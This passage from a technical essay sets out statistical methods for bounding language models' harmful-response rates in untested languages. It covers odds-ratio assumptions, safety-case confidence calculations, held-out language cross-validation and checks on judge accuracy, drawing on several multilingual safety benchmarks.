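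### Assuming that untested languages are no safer

A tester might instead assume only that the average failure rate is at least as high in untested languages as in tested ones. For XL-SafetyBench, the average over all languages would then be at least 44.8%, but it could still be as high as 99.92%.

In Manski and Molinari's study, a similar assumption was far more useful because it worked in the other direction. People mostly got tested because they had symptoms or had met someone infected, so untested people were probably infected less often. This assumption cut the upper limit to 51.7% in Illinois, 64.5% in New York and 51.0% in Italy. The limits remained high mainly because the tests missed infections, and Manski and Molinari assumed that up to 40% of people who tested negative had been infected. A judge that misses unsafe answers causes the same problem, because the error affects the estimate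 for every untested language.

The assumption that untested languages are no safer than tested ones is false as a claim about every individual language. Some models fail most often in English, and LinguaSafe found Claude less vulnerable in Arabic and Thai than in English, though also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The assumption is more plausible as a claim about averages. Mustafa and Wu cite MultiJail's finding that models gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

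A tester can reverse the direction by choosing the languages in which the model is likely to do worst. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes the same strategy in engineering. Engineers test a system with more of the situations in which it tends to fail than it would meet in use, so its failure rate in use should be no higher than in the test. If ten languages chosen for their difficulty had an average rate of 44.8%, that would be an upper limit for the average in the rest.

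Salako and colleagues attach a probability to the claim that real use is no worse than the test, because engineers may misjudge which situations are hardest. Misjudgment is a serious risk with languages, because the worst language differs between models. The tester should also choose only languages that the model understands, since nonsensical answers usually count as safe.

### A limit on the odds

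When the tested languages are probably the safer ones, an upper limit requires an assumption about how much safer they are. Let G be the largest plausible ratio between the odds of failure in untested and tested languages, using the average rate in each group. If the tested average is m, the upper limit for the untested average is

Gm/(1 − m + Gm).

If G is 1, the untested languages fail no more often than the tested ones on average. The table shows the limit for the mean rate in XL-SafetyBench and for Claude-4.5-Sonnet alone.

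| G | Mean over ten models (44.8%) | Claude-4.5-Sonnet (2.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 2.8% |
| 1.5 | 55% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 62% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 71% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 89% | 22% |

Because only ten of thousands of languages were tested, these limits are nearly the same for the average over all languages. They leave out noise from the prompts, which would add about one percentage point to the 62%. They also leave out the usual uncertainty from sampling languages, because G replaces it, so they are only as reliable as the value of G.

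These limits on averages also restrict how many languages can have very high rates. If the average over the untested languages is at most 5.4%, no more than 27% of them can have a rate above 20%, because a larger share would push the average over 5.4% even if all the others had a rate of zero.

A developer can also start from the claim and calculate the ratio it implies. For Claude-4.5-Sonnet, an average rate of 10% in the untested languages would correspond to a ratio of 3.9. Reviewers then only need to judge whether a ratio above 3.9 is plausible.

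### What could justify a value of G

Comparisons between already tested languages give a first idea of the ratio. S-Eval, one of the benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review, reports safety scores of 55.85% in Chinese and 46.15% in Swahili. If all other responses count as failures, the odds of failure are about 1.5 times as high in Swahili as in Chinese. MultiJail's threefold difference in rates is slightly more than threefold in odds. For example, an increase in the rate from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by 3.9.

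The ratio varies widely between models in the scores that Yong and colleagues reprint. Suppose a tester had covered only Chinese and the five European languages in the table, leaving out Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Bengali. The odds of a harmful response in the four omitted languages were 1.5 times those in the other six for PaLM 2, 2.5 times for ChatGPT and 12 times for Vicuna. All three models are old, and a current model's ratio could be lower or higher. A developer can't use one model's value of G for another without further evidence.

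These ratios are probably too low for most untested languages, because Bengali and Swahili have far more speakers than most of those languages, and usually more text. Ivanova's test of Qwen2.5-14B found a much larger ratio, more than 200, between Tajik and English. If some languages are like Tajik, G can stay small only as an average over many languages. Translation may also hide part of the gap. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* warns that prompts written in English may draw harmful answers more reliably in English than in other languages.

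The best evidence would be a small random sample of the untested languages, measured with the same prompts. A developer with this sample hardly needs G, because the sample alone supports a limit. G is useful when such a sample is impossible, for example because nobody can find translators for many of the languages.

### How doubt enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways, and some AI developers have begun to as well. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue for quantifying how much confidence a safety case's claim deserves, because its assumptions, reasoning and evidence can each be wrong.

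Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give the example of a system that handles 4,602 test cases without a failure. The tester can then claim with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. This claim assumes that the tester would notice every failure and that the test cases resemble real use. Any doubt about either assumption lowers the confidence below 99%. There is reason to doubt both when the tested languages were chosen for convenience and the judge is imperfect.

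The calculation for a language claim works the same way. Suppose reviewers think there is an 80% probability that all the assumptions behind a 95% bound hold. If they do hold, the bound is right with probability 95%. If they don't, it may still be right by luck, but nothing guarantees it. The guaranteed probability is therefore

0.80 × 0.95 = 76%.

The probability that the bound is right could be at most 96%, and only if the bound were always right when the assumptions failed. Strictly, the 95% describes the procedure before the tester sees the data, and a Bayesian would instead use the probability that the bound is right given the data.

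Small doubts about several assumptions can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If three assumptions are independent and each is 93% probable, the probability that all three hold is 80%. If the doubts may be related, the safe method is to add them, and three doubts of 7% leave a probability of 79%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied both methods, which it calls "product" and "sum of doubts", to a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. According to the paper, high confidence is likely to be even harder to reach for a complete case, although several different arguments for the same claim might help.

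Doubt also affects the failure rate that a cautious developer should plan for. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the upper limit on the probability of failure at the next use as

pq + (1 − p)h,

where p is the probability that the safety claim is true, q is the failure rate claimed, and h is the worst rate possible if the claim is false. For a new aircraft with a claimed failure rate of one in a billion flights, 99% confidence in that claim and a worst case of one in 1,000, the limit is about one in 100,000. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

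Suppose a developer is 80% sure that a model's failure rate in some untested language is at most 5%, but has no upper limit on the rate if that claim is wrong. The formula gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%. Tightening the claim from 5% to 1% with the same confidence would lower the result only to 20.8%, so reducing the 20% doubt would help far more.

A few tests in the language itself reduce the doubt quickly. The 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues calculates the effect with conservative Bayesian inference. The expert states only one belief, such as "80% sure that the rate is at most 5%", instead of the complete prior that an ordinary Bayesian analysis needs. The calculation then uses the prior that gives the worst result among those that fit this belief. After 20 safe responses in a row, the 24% falls to 5.4%, because a rate near 100% is no longer believable. Further safe responses bring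 the figure closer to 5% but never below it, since the expert expressed no belief about lower rates.

The drop from 24% to 5.4% assumes a perfect judge and independent prompts. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how to drop the independence assumption. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that assuming independence can, but does not always, produce extremely optimistic claims. The remedy is a wider model that includes the doubtful assumption as a special case. Similarly, using G makes equal average rates in tested and untested languages one possibility among several, rather than an assumption.

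The 80% is a judgement, and experts differ. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 safety experts to assess the same safety function. Most were fairly confident that it met a certain standard, but three gave it a very high failure rate. A developer should therefore ask several independent reviewers for their estimates and publish the range.

### A claim written out

The following claim is for an imaginary developer whose model had the same average rate as Claude-4.5-Sonnet in ten tested languages, 2.8%.

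> This claim covers one version of the model and 60 listed languages, each in a named script. In all 60, the model gave relevant answers to at least 80% of a set of harmless prompts. Testers measured its failure rate in ten of them. In the other 50, the average failure rate on the same kind of prompts, counting each language equally, is at most 10%. We have 95% confidence in this limit if three assumptions hold. First, the odds of failure, calculated from average failure rates, are at most three times as high in the 50 languages as in the ten, including any effect of earlier repairs. Second, the labels in the ten languages are accurate. Third, the test prompts are a representative sample of that kind of prompt. Independent reviewers put the probability that all three hold at 80% or more, so our overall confidence is at least 76%. We claim no limit for any single language.

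The 10% comes from two steps. The upper limit for the ten tested languages rises from 2.8% to 3.5% when we allow for noise from the prompts, taking into account the three wordings of each request. A G of 3 then raises it to 9.8%. If the claim is true, at most nine of the 50 untested languages have a failure rate above 50%, because ten such languages alone would push the average above 10%.

The first assumption is the weakest. With Vicuna's ratio of 12 instead of 3, the limit would be 30%. A developer who can't persuade reviewers that the ratio is at most 3 could claim the 30% limit. If the reviewers then put the probability that all three assumptions hold at 95%, the overall confidence would rise to 90%.

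Nuclear engineers in Britain made a similar trade in the early 1990s, when they assessed the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in an emergency. The original target was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system. The regulators accepted this weaker claim, and later tests supported that claim with high confidence.

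## Testing the extrapolation on held-out languages

Any limit for untested languages depends on assumptions, such as a bell curve, a prior or a ratio like G. A tester has no results from those languages to check the assumptions against, but can try them out on tested languages. In a held-out test, the tester sets aside one tested language, predicts its failure rate from the others and compares the prediction with the measured rate. Leave-one-language-out testing repeats this for every tested language, while leave-one-family-out testing sets aside all the languages of a family at once.

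### Three ways to score the predictions

The simplest way to predict a language's rate is to average the rates of the other languages. In XL-SafetyBench, the nine languages other than Arabic average 43.4%, but Arabic's rate is 57.0%, so the prediction is 13.6 points too low. For English, it is 11.4 points too high. The mean absolute error across the ten languages is 6.0 points.

A tester can also check how often prediction intervals contain the measured rate. The 95% interval for Arabic, calculated from the other nine languages, runs from 29.7% to 57.1% and only just contains Arabic's measured rate. The intervals for the other nine languages also contain their measured rates. This is weak evidence that the method works, because intervals that were right only 80% of the time would still have an 11% chance of containing all ten rates.

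The third measure is whether the predictions rank cases correctly. Here they rank the ten languages in reverse order, because each prediction is the average of the other nine rates, and leaving out a high rate lowers that average. A method can rank badly with only a modest average error, or get every rate wrong and still rank well. The intervals matter most for setting a safety limit.

The ten signed errors add up to exactly zero, as they would for any ten rates. This test can show how widely rates vary, but it can't show that untested languages have higher rates on average than tested ones. If the evaluators chose languages in which the model is safer, the held-out languages were chosen that way too.

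### Leaving out a language but not its relatives

When a tester holds out Spanish, the data still includes French, a related language. If related languages have similar failure rates, Spanish is easier to predict than a language from an untested family, so the test overstates the method's accuracy on such languages.

*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in ecology, with neighbouring sites and related species. In one example, hyenas' movements depend partly on tree cover and partly on the group they live in. If each group keeps to areas with a particular tree cover, a statistical model may attribute differences between groups to tree cover. It will still predict a randomly held-out observation well, because the training data include that animal's group, but it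 may fail on a new group. A model of failure rates could similarly attribute a difference between language families to script.

The remedy is blocked cross-validation, which holds out whole groups. In simulations and case studies, Roberts and colleagues found that tests on randomly held-out data underestimated the error, even for mixed models, which include the hierarchical models described earlier. Blocked tests came closer to the true error.

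Suppose that, in the invented population (mean log-odds −3, family standard deviation 1, language standard deviation 0.7), each tested family has five languages, all measured exactly. A held-out language then has four tested relatives, and the typical error in predicting its log-odds is 0.77. The typical error for a language from an untested family is 1.22. A tester who based a 95% upper limit on the smaller error would set it at a failure rate of 15%. About one in seven languages from new families would exceed that limit, instead of the intended one in twenty.

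Holding out the five Indo-European languages in XL-SafetyBench one at a time gives an average prediction error of 4.1 points. Holding out all five together raises it to 5.1. The other five languages have no tested relatives, so both tests give them the same average error, 7.8 points.

Blocking can also make a method look worse than it is. Without the Indo-European languages, only five rates remain, and the 95% interval for the next language widens to 22–72%. Roberts and colleagues warn that removing a block may remove a range of conditions from the data, so that the test measures extrapolation when the aim was to predict ordinary cases.

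Which languages to hold out together therefore depends on the claim. If several Romance languages have been tested and the claim is about another one, leaving out one language at a time is suitable. A claim about new language families requires leaving out whole families. For a claim about languages with little digital text, the tester should hold out all the tested languages with the least text at once and predict their results from the other languages.

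### Ranking responses in an unseen language

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* includes a held-out test on safety data. Researchers at Stanford University tested 61 configurations of 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, running most models at several settings for how randomly they choose their words. Each configuration answered MultiJail's 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, and GPT-5.2 judged the resulting 1.9 million responses. Two people who checked 300 of its labels agreed with 93% and 97% of them, though for most languages they relied on Google Translate.

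The researchers analysed the responses with an item response model, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. For model configuration j, prompt i and language L, it gives

log-odds of a safe response = α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)].

Here θ_j is the general safety of configuration j, and δ_jL is how much safer or less safe it is in language L. β_i is the difficulty of prompt i in English, γ_L is the difficulty that language L adds to every prompt, and τ_iL is the further difficulty it adds to prompt i. The multiplier α_i is larger for prompts that separate safe configurations from unsafe ones more sharply. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

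Suppose α is 1, θ is 1 and β is −2. The log-odds of a safe response in English are then 3, and the failure rate is 4.7%. In another language where γ is 0.5, the prompt's τ is 1 and δ is 0, the log-odds fall to 1.5 and the failure rate rises to 18.2%.

The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because raising γ by 1 and lowering every τ by 1 changes no prediction. The researchers therefore used a prior that pulls most values of τ towards zero. They also chose the 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages and held the τ values for those prompts close to zero.

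They scored predictions by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a method assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen unsafe response than to a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. As in ecology, the random split gave the most optimistic result, with an average AUC of 0.939 when a random fifth of the data was held out. The AUC was 0.875 when a whole language was held out, ranging from 0.765 to 0.910 between languages, and 0.834 when a whole family of models, such as GPT, was held out.

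The ten languages belong to eight families, and only English, Italian and Bengali are related. Leaving out one language therefore usually leaves out its whole family, which makes this test harder than it would be on most benchmarks.

AUC doesn't change when every prediction is wrong by the same amount in log-odds. Suppose a method predicts failure rates of 1%, 2% and 5% for three prompts in a new language. Multiplying the odds by 25 changes these to 20%, 34% and 57%. The order stays the same, and so does the AUC, but the average rate rises from 2.7% to 37%. An AUC of 0.875 therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in an unseen language. That rate depends on the new language's γ and δ, and data from other languages can show only how much γ and δ tend to vary between languages.

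The comparison with simpler methods is also incomplete. Methods that needed rates from the held-out language had none to use and scored 0.5. Predicting from each configuration's overall rate scored 0.701. None of the seven methods used a prompt's average rate in the other nine languages, which is the obvious baseline because every language has the same prompts. Part of the 0.875 may therefore reflect which prompts are hard in every language.

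The extra difficulty of single prompts, τ, can't be estimated from other languages. Including τ raised the AUC by 0.052 in the random split but added nothing when a language was held out. Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ. Translation quality explained about 1%, though a few serious errors had large effects, such as a Bengali translation that changed illegal drugs to medicine.

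### When English is the least safe language

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the failure rate was higher in English than in any of the other nine languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Counting each model once, English had the highest failure rate in six of 16 models. If the ten languages were exchangeable, it would do so in about one model in ten.

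Grok's average failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In its configurations without step-by-step reasoning, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. When the researchers removed responses that showed poor comprehension, the rates changed by less than one percentage point, and English stayed at least 6 points above Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

Models might do worst in English because people wrote the prompts in English and then translated them. The researchers doubt this because all the models received the same prompts, yet the GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. English was also worst in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a second benchmark, although the pattern disappeared in eight Grok configurations and appeared in eight GPT ones. XSafety's prompts are also translated from English, so only a benchmark with matched prompts originally written in other languages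 could settle the question.

*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on harmful prompts in nine languages, five of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 17 settings. In 16 of these, responses were safer in English than on average in the other eight languages. The exception was Gemma 3 27B, which gave safe responses 90.8% of the time in English and 93.1% on average in the other languages.

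A tester therefore can't assume that English is the safest language for a model without checking. For Grok, the odds of failure in Bengali were half those in English, so a limit that assumed English was safest would be needlessly high. Assuming from Grok's results that English is the least safe language would be more dangerous, because it would make the limit too low for many GPT models. A method that predicts failure rates has to let the direction of the language effect differ between models.

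### Predicting scores in mathematics

A test on mathematics comes closer to measuring the error in a predicted rate. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on school arithmetic in 15 languages. Native speakers checked 100 problem templates in each language, and each template yielded 20 versions with different names and numbers. After two exclusions, the analysis covers 46 model settings, counting a model with and without reasoning as two settings.

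The researchers fitted a hierarchical model that predicts accuracy from features of the language and the AI model. The language features include the number of web pages in a large public archive and the grammatical distance from English. They left out each language in turn, refitted the hierarchical model and predicted accuracy in that language from its features.

The average error was 3.2 percentage points for a language's accuracy averaged over the models, and 6.0 points for one model in one language. These errors were 63% and 39% smaller than those from using each model's average in the other languages as the prediction. The predicted and measured scores of single models had a correlation of 0.96, but the models' average scores ranged from about 5% to 95%, so predictions based only on each model's overall strength would also produce a high correlation.

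The language features explain 92% of the variance between languages but only 23% of the model-by-language variance, the variation in how well particular models do in particular languages. It is therefore much easier to predict that Marathi is hard for models in general than which model will fail in it. A safety claim concerns a single model, so it needs the second kind of prediction.

The unexplained variation is large. Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate its standard deviation at 0.25 in log-odds for languages and 0.58 for pairs of model and language. If the known features imply a 10% chance that a model answers a problem wrongly, the actual chance in a new language would fall between about 3% and 28% in 95% of cases. An average error of six percentage points may be acceptable for a model that solves 70% of the problems, but it is twice the failure rate of a model that gives unsafe responses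 to 3% of prompts.

The largest errors were far above six points. Apertus-70B scored 23% in English against a predicted 75%, although English has more text than any other language. Several large models also fell well below their predicted scores in Estonian. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct averaged 74.7% over the 15 languages but solved only 19.3% of the problems in Estonian.

Eleven of the 15 languages are Indo-European. When the researchers held out Danish, the data still included English, German, Dutch and Icelandic, which are also Germanic. Only Arabic, Chinese, Estonian and Japanese had no relatives in the data, so the average errors are weak evidence of how accurate the predictions would be for new language families. For safety, features other than language family may also matter, such as which languages the refusal training covered.

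### A few prompts in the new language

Adding some results from the new language can improve a prediction considerably. Enevoldsen and colleagues repeated their test with 1 to 20 templates from the otherwise held-out language, each in 20 versions. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

| Templates in the new language | One model | Language average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
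| 1 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Using one or two templates made the predictions worse, probably because the hierarchical model assumes a template is equally hard in every language. A separate analysis showed that a template's difficulty varies a lot between languages. If one template is unusually hard in Estonian, the hierarchical model will overestimate how hard Estonian is. Extra versions of that template don't help, because they are unusually hard in Estonian too. With all 100 templates, going from 10 versions of each to 20 reduced the standard error by only 3%. A safety tester with a small budget should therefore spend it on different prompts rather than on rewordings of the same few.

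The invented population gives a rough idea of how much we can learn about safety from such prompts. A language from an untested family had a 95% upper limit of 27% before any testing. The next table shows how this limit falls if the model responds safely to all of a few independent prompts in that language.

| Prompts, all with safe responses | Limit from these prompts alone | Limit including the other languages |
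|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 27% |
| 10 | 26% | 12% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| 75 | 3.9% | 3.5% |

By 75 prompts, data from the other languages add little. The last column also assumes that the bell curve holds and that its mean and spread are known exactly.

The prompts alone are useful for finding a collapse, with no need to assume a bell curve. If a model fails on 80% of prompts in a language, the chance of ten safe responses in a row is about one in ten million. At a failure rate of 50%, it is about one in 1,000. Ten varied prompts in each of 100 languages would therefore expose nearly every collapse, provided the translations are sound and the judge recognises unsafe responses.

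### Whether the judge works in a new language

The judge itself may be less accurate in a language it was not trained on. Joshi and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA tested this for CultureGuard, the safety classifier mentioned earlier. They trained versions of it on two, four, six, nine and 12 languages and tested each version on two data sets of 17 languages. They scored each version by F1, which combines missed harm and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect classifier.

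The classifier scored 79.1% on the prompts in the first data set when trained only in English and Hindi. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised this to 84.3%, although 13 of the 17 test languages were still missing from its training data. It scored 85.0% with nine training languages and 85.3% with 12. On the prompts in the second data set, the score rose from 70.7% with two languages to 78.6% with four and 79.0% with nine. This is fairly good evidence that the ability to recognise harm carries over to languages outside the training data.

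However, the new languages were not very different from the training languages. Across both data sets, the nine-language version was tested on 11 languages it had not been trained on, and eight of them were Indo-European, such as Dutch, Danish and Portuguese. Hebrew is related to Arabic, which was in the training data. Only Korean and Finnish had no relatives in the training data. All 11 languages have a good deal of digital text.

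The scores are also averages over trained and new languages. If the classifier's score dropped from 85% to 60% in one of the 17 languages, the average would fall by only 1.5 points. An evaluator who wants to use such a classifier in Finnish needs its score in Finnish, with separate figures for missed harm and false alarms.

### How many checks a sample allows

Testing on ten languages gives fewer than ten independent checks. XL-SafetyBench covers six language families, so holding out one family at a time gives at most six checks. Even these aren't fully independent, because the predictions for any two families use mostly the same data.

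Suppose a tester wants to distinguish a method whose 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time from one whose intervals contain it only 80% of the time. The tester makes one prediction for each language family and accepts the method if no more than a set number of intervals miss the true value. The calculation assumes that the checks are independent.

| Families checked | Misses allowed | Chance that the good method passes | Chance that the poor method passes |
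|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 97% | 66% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 38% |
| 30 | 3 | 94% | 12% |

With six families, the poor method passes about two-thirds of the time. A test with thirty families would be reasonably informative, but most multilingual safety benchmarks cover fewer than thirty languages.

A convincing test would also have to draw its new languages at random from the target population, because only a random sample can show whether the untested languages are worse on average. The developer should publish a predicted rate and an upper limit for each new language before anyone tests it, and should not add safety training in those languages in the meantime. The predictions must all be for the same version of the same model.

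Testers would then need enough prompts to measure each rate well, translations checked by native speakers, and a judge whose errors they have measured in each language. The translations need particular care, because native speakers who rated 945 of MultiJail's translated prompts for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found noticeable problems in 11%. The results should include the error in both log-odds and percentage points, the share of languages whose measured rates exceed their predicted limits, and every language where the prediction was far off.

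The results from 30 randomly chosen languages would be useful even if the prediction method failed the test. If all 30 failure rates were below some threshold, the developer could say with 95% confidence that at most 9.5% of the target languages had failure rates above it, without a statistical model of how languages differ.
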